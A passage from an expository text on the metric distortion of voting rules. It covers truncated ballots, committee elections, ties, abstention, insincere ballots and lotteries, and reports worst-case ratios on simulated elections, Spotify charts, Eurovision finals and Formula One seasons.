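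The guarantee over all possible ballots also gets worse. With m candidates and one name per ballot, the lowest possible distortion is 2m − 1. Sun and Zhu find that with two names it is m − 1 for six or more candidates, 4.12 for five and 3.83 for four. For six or more, their rule elects any candidate ranked first on at least half the ballots, and otherwise the candidate named on the most ballots. For t names, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2m/t − 1, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove an upper bound of 6m/t + 1. With ten candidates and five names, these bounds are 3 and 13, but an organiser can guarantee 9 by ignoring every name after the second.

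Omitting the bottom half of each ranking may do less harm with real ballots than in the worst case. Anagnostides and colleagues simulated 50 voters with random rankings of four to ten candidates, and found that knowing the bottom half hardly lowered the best achievable ratio.

For committees under the sum cost, voters need to list at least as many names as there are seats to guarantee a finite ratio. If everyone lists the same t < k names, where k is the number of seats, at least one seat must go to a candidate nobody listed. That candidate could be far away while all the voters and other candidates are at a single point, which makes the ratio infinite. If t is at least k, a rule can fill the seats one at a time, each time electing the remaining candidate with the most first places. Every ballot still has a name on it in each round, and the rule has distortion at most 2m − 1.

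Short ballots also complicate the q-cost, because a voter who lists fewer than q members of a committee doesn't reveal which member is her q-th nearest. For q = 1, we can still write the program for W by requiring that her cost be no more than her distance to each member of W. But if a voter lists nobody on the rival committee, we have to try each of its k members as her nearest. Each such voter multiplies the number of programs by k, so an exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

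Lotteries depend less on complete rankings. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that electing a random voter's favourite keeps its guarantee when voters give only their first choices. Likewise, seating a random voter's top k candidates requires only k names from that voter.

### Ties, missing voters and insincere ballots

Ruling out ties in distance wouldn't lower the worst ratio, because a small change to the distances can break the ties, as Cembrano and Shahkarami note for their own lower bounds. One way is to mix the worst distances with a tiny share of distances that fit the ballots without ties, though this may not be possible if everyone has to be on a line. If a voter marks a tie on her ballot to show that two candidates are equally far from her, the organiser can add that as a constraint. If she only means that she couldn't decide, the organiser should leave out the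 comparison.

When some voters don't vote, the guarantee for those who do still limits the cost to everyone. Suppose a fraction ε of the voters are missing and the winner's ratio among the rest is at most δ. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the ratio for the whole population is at most

δ + (δ + 1) × ε/(1 − ε).

With δ = 3, the bound is 3.44 if a tenth of the voters are missing and 7 if half are. It is tight because all the missing voters could be at the same point as the losing candidate.

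Insincere ballots are harder to handle because they add false constraints. An organiser who assumes a limit on how many there are can subtract that limit from the winner's support. In the 60/40 election, if at most ten voters misreport, at least 50 truly prefer a, and the bound rises from 7/3 to 3. For an undominated committee, the organiser can add the limit, as a fraction of all voters, to α before applying Peters's bound.

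Another option is a rule that gives voters no reason to lie. Frank and Lederer note that electing a random voter's favourite is such a rule. Seating a random voter's top k is another, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and the voter then wants her true favourites seated. The guarantee of 3 − 2/n for this second rule holds for the sum cost and for the q-cost with q above k/2. To prove it for the sum cost, we pair the members of the drawn committee with those of the best one, apply the four-point inequality to each pair, and average over the draws as before.

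### Ratios on simulated and real ballots

Frank and Lederer calculated worst-case ratios for five single-winner lotteries on 840,000 simulated elections. They generated the ballots in 14 ways, including random rankings and random positions in a cube, with 5, 10 or 15 candidates and between 11 and 201 voters. The average ratio was usually between 2 and 2.5. The lottery with the best guarantee of the five, 2.753, averaged between 2 and 2.15 in nearly all settings. Two kinds of maximal lottery had almost the same averages, although one has distortion 3 and the other, which ignores the size of each majority, has distortion 4. So a better theoretical guarantee may make little difference on typical ballots.

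These averages still assume the worst distances for each set of ballots, so the true losses may be smaller. For completely random rankings and many voters, Frank and Lederer prove that any deterministic rule with finite distortion has an expected worst ratio close to 2 + 1/(m − 1), or 2.25 with five candidates and 2.07 with fifteen, so the choice of rule hardly matters when no candidate stands out. With more structured ballots, electing a random voter's favourite did noticeably worse than the other lotteries, because it can miss a compromise candidate whom many voters rank second.

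They found a similar pattern in Spotify's daily charts for 2017, with countries as voters and songs as candidates. Most of these elections had 40 to 50 voters and about 20 songs. In the first three months, one song was often so dominant that every lottery except the one that picks a random voter's favourite had a very low ratio.

Anagnostides and colleagues applied the linear program to the Eurovision Song Contest finals of 2004 to 2008. Between 36 and 43 countries voted each year, and each gave points to ten of the 24 or 25 finalists. The general bound for such ballots is at least 15, but the winners' worst-case ratios were between 1.18 and 1.41. Every year, the winner also had the lowest worst-case ratio. The ratios are this low partly because the linear program also assumed that each finalist country is at distance zero from its favourite entry.

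In each of the five contests, the three entries with the lowest worst ratios all had ratios of at most 1.53 against any other entry. By the shortcut for the sum cost, a committee of these three has a total cost at most 1.53 times that of the best committee of three.

In the Formula One data, each race counts as a voter that ranks the drivers by finishing order. The lowest worst-case ratio in each season from 2016 to 2020 was between 1.67 and 2.83. The champion had the lowest ratio every year except 2016, when Lewis Hamilton had 2.83 and the champion, Nico Rosberg, had 3. In 2020, Hamilton's ratio was 1.67, but the next two drivers had 5 and 5.67, so the same shortcut gives a bound as high as 5.67 for a committee of the top three. Those high ratios may come from comparisons with Hamilton, who would also be on the committee, so comparing the three only with the other twenty drivers could give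 a much lower bound.
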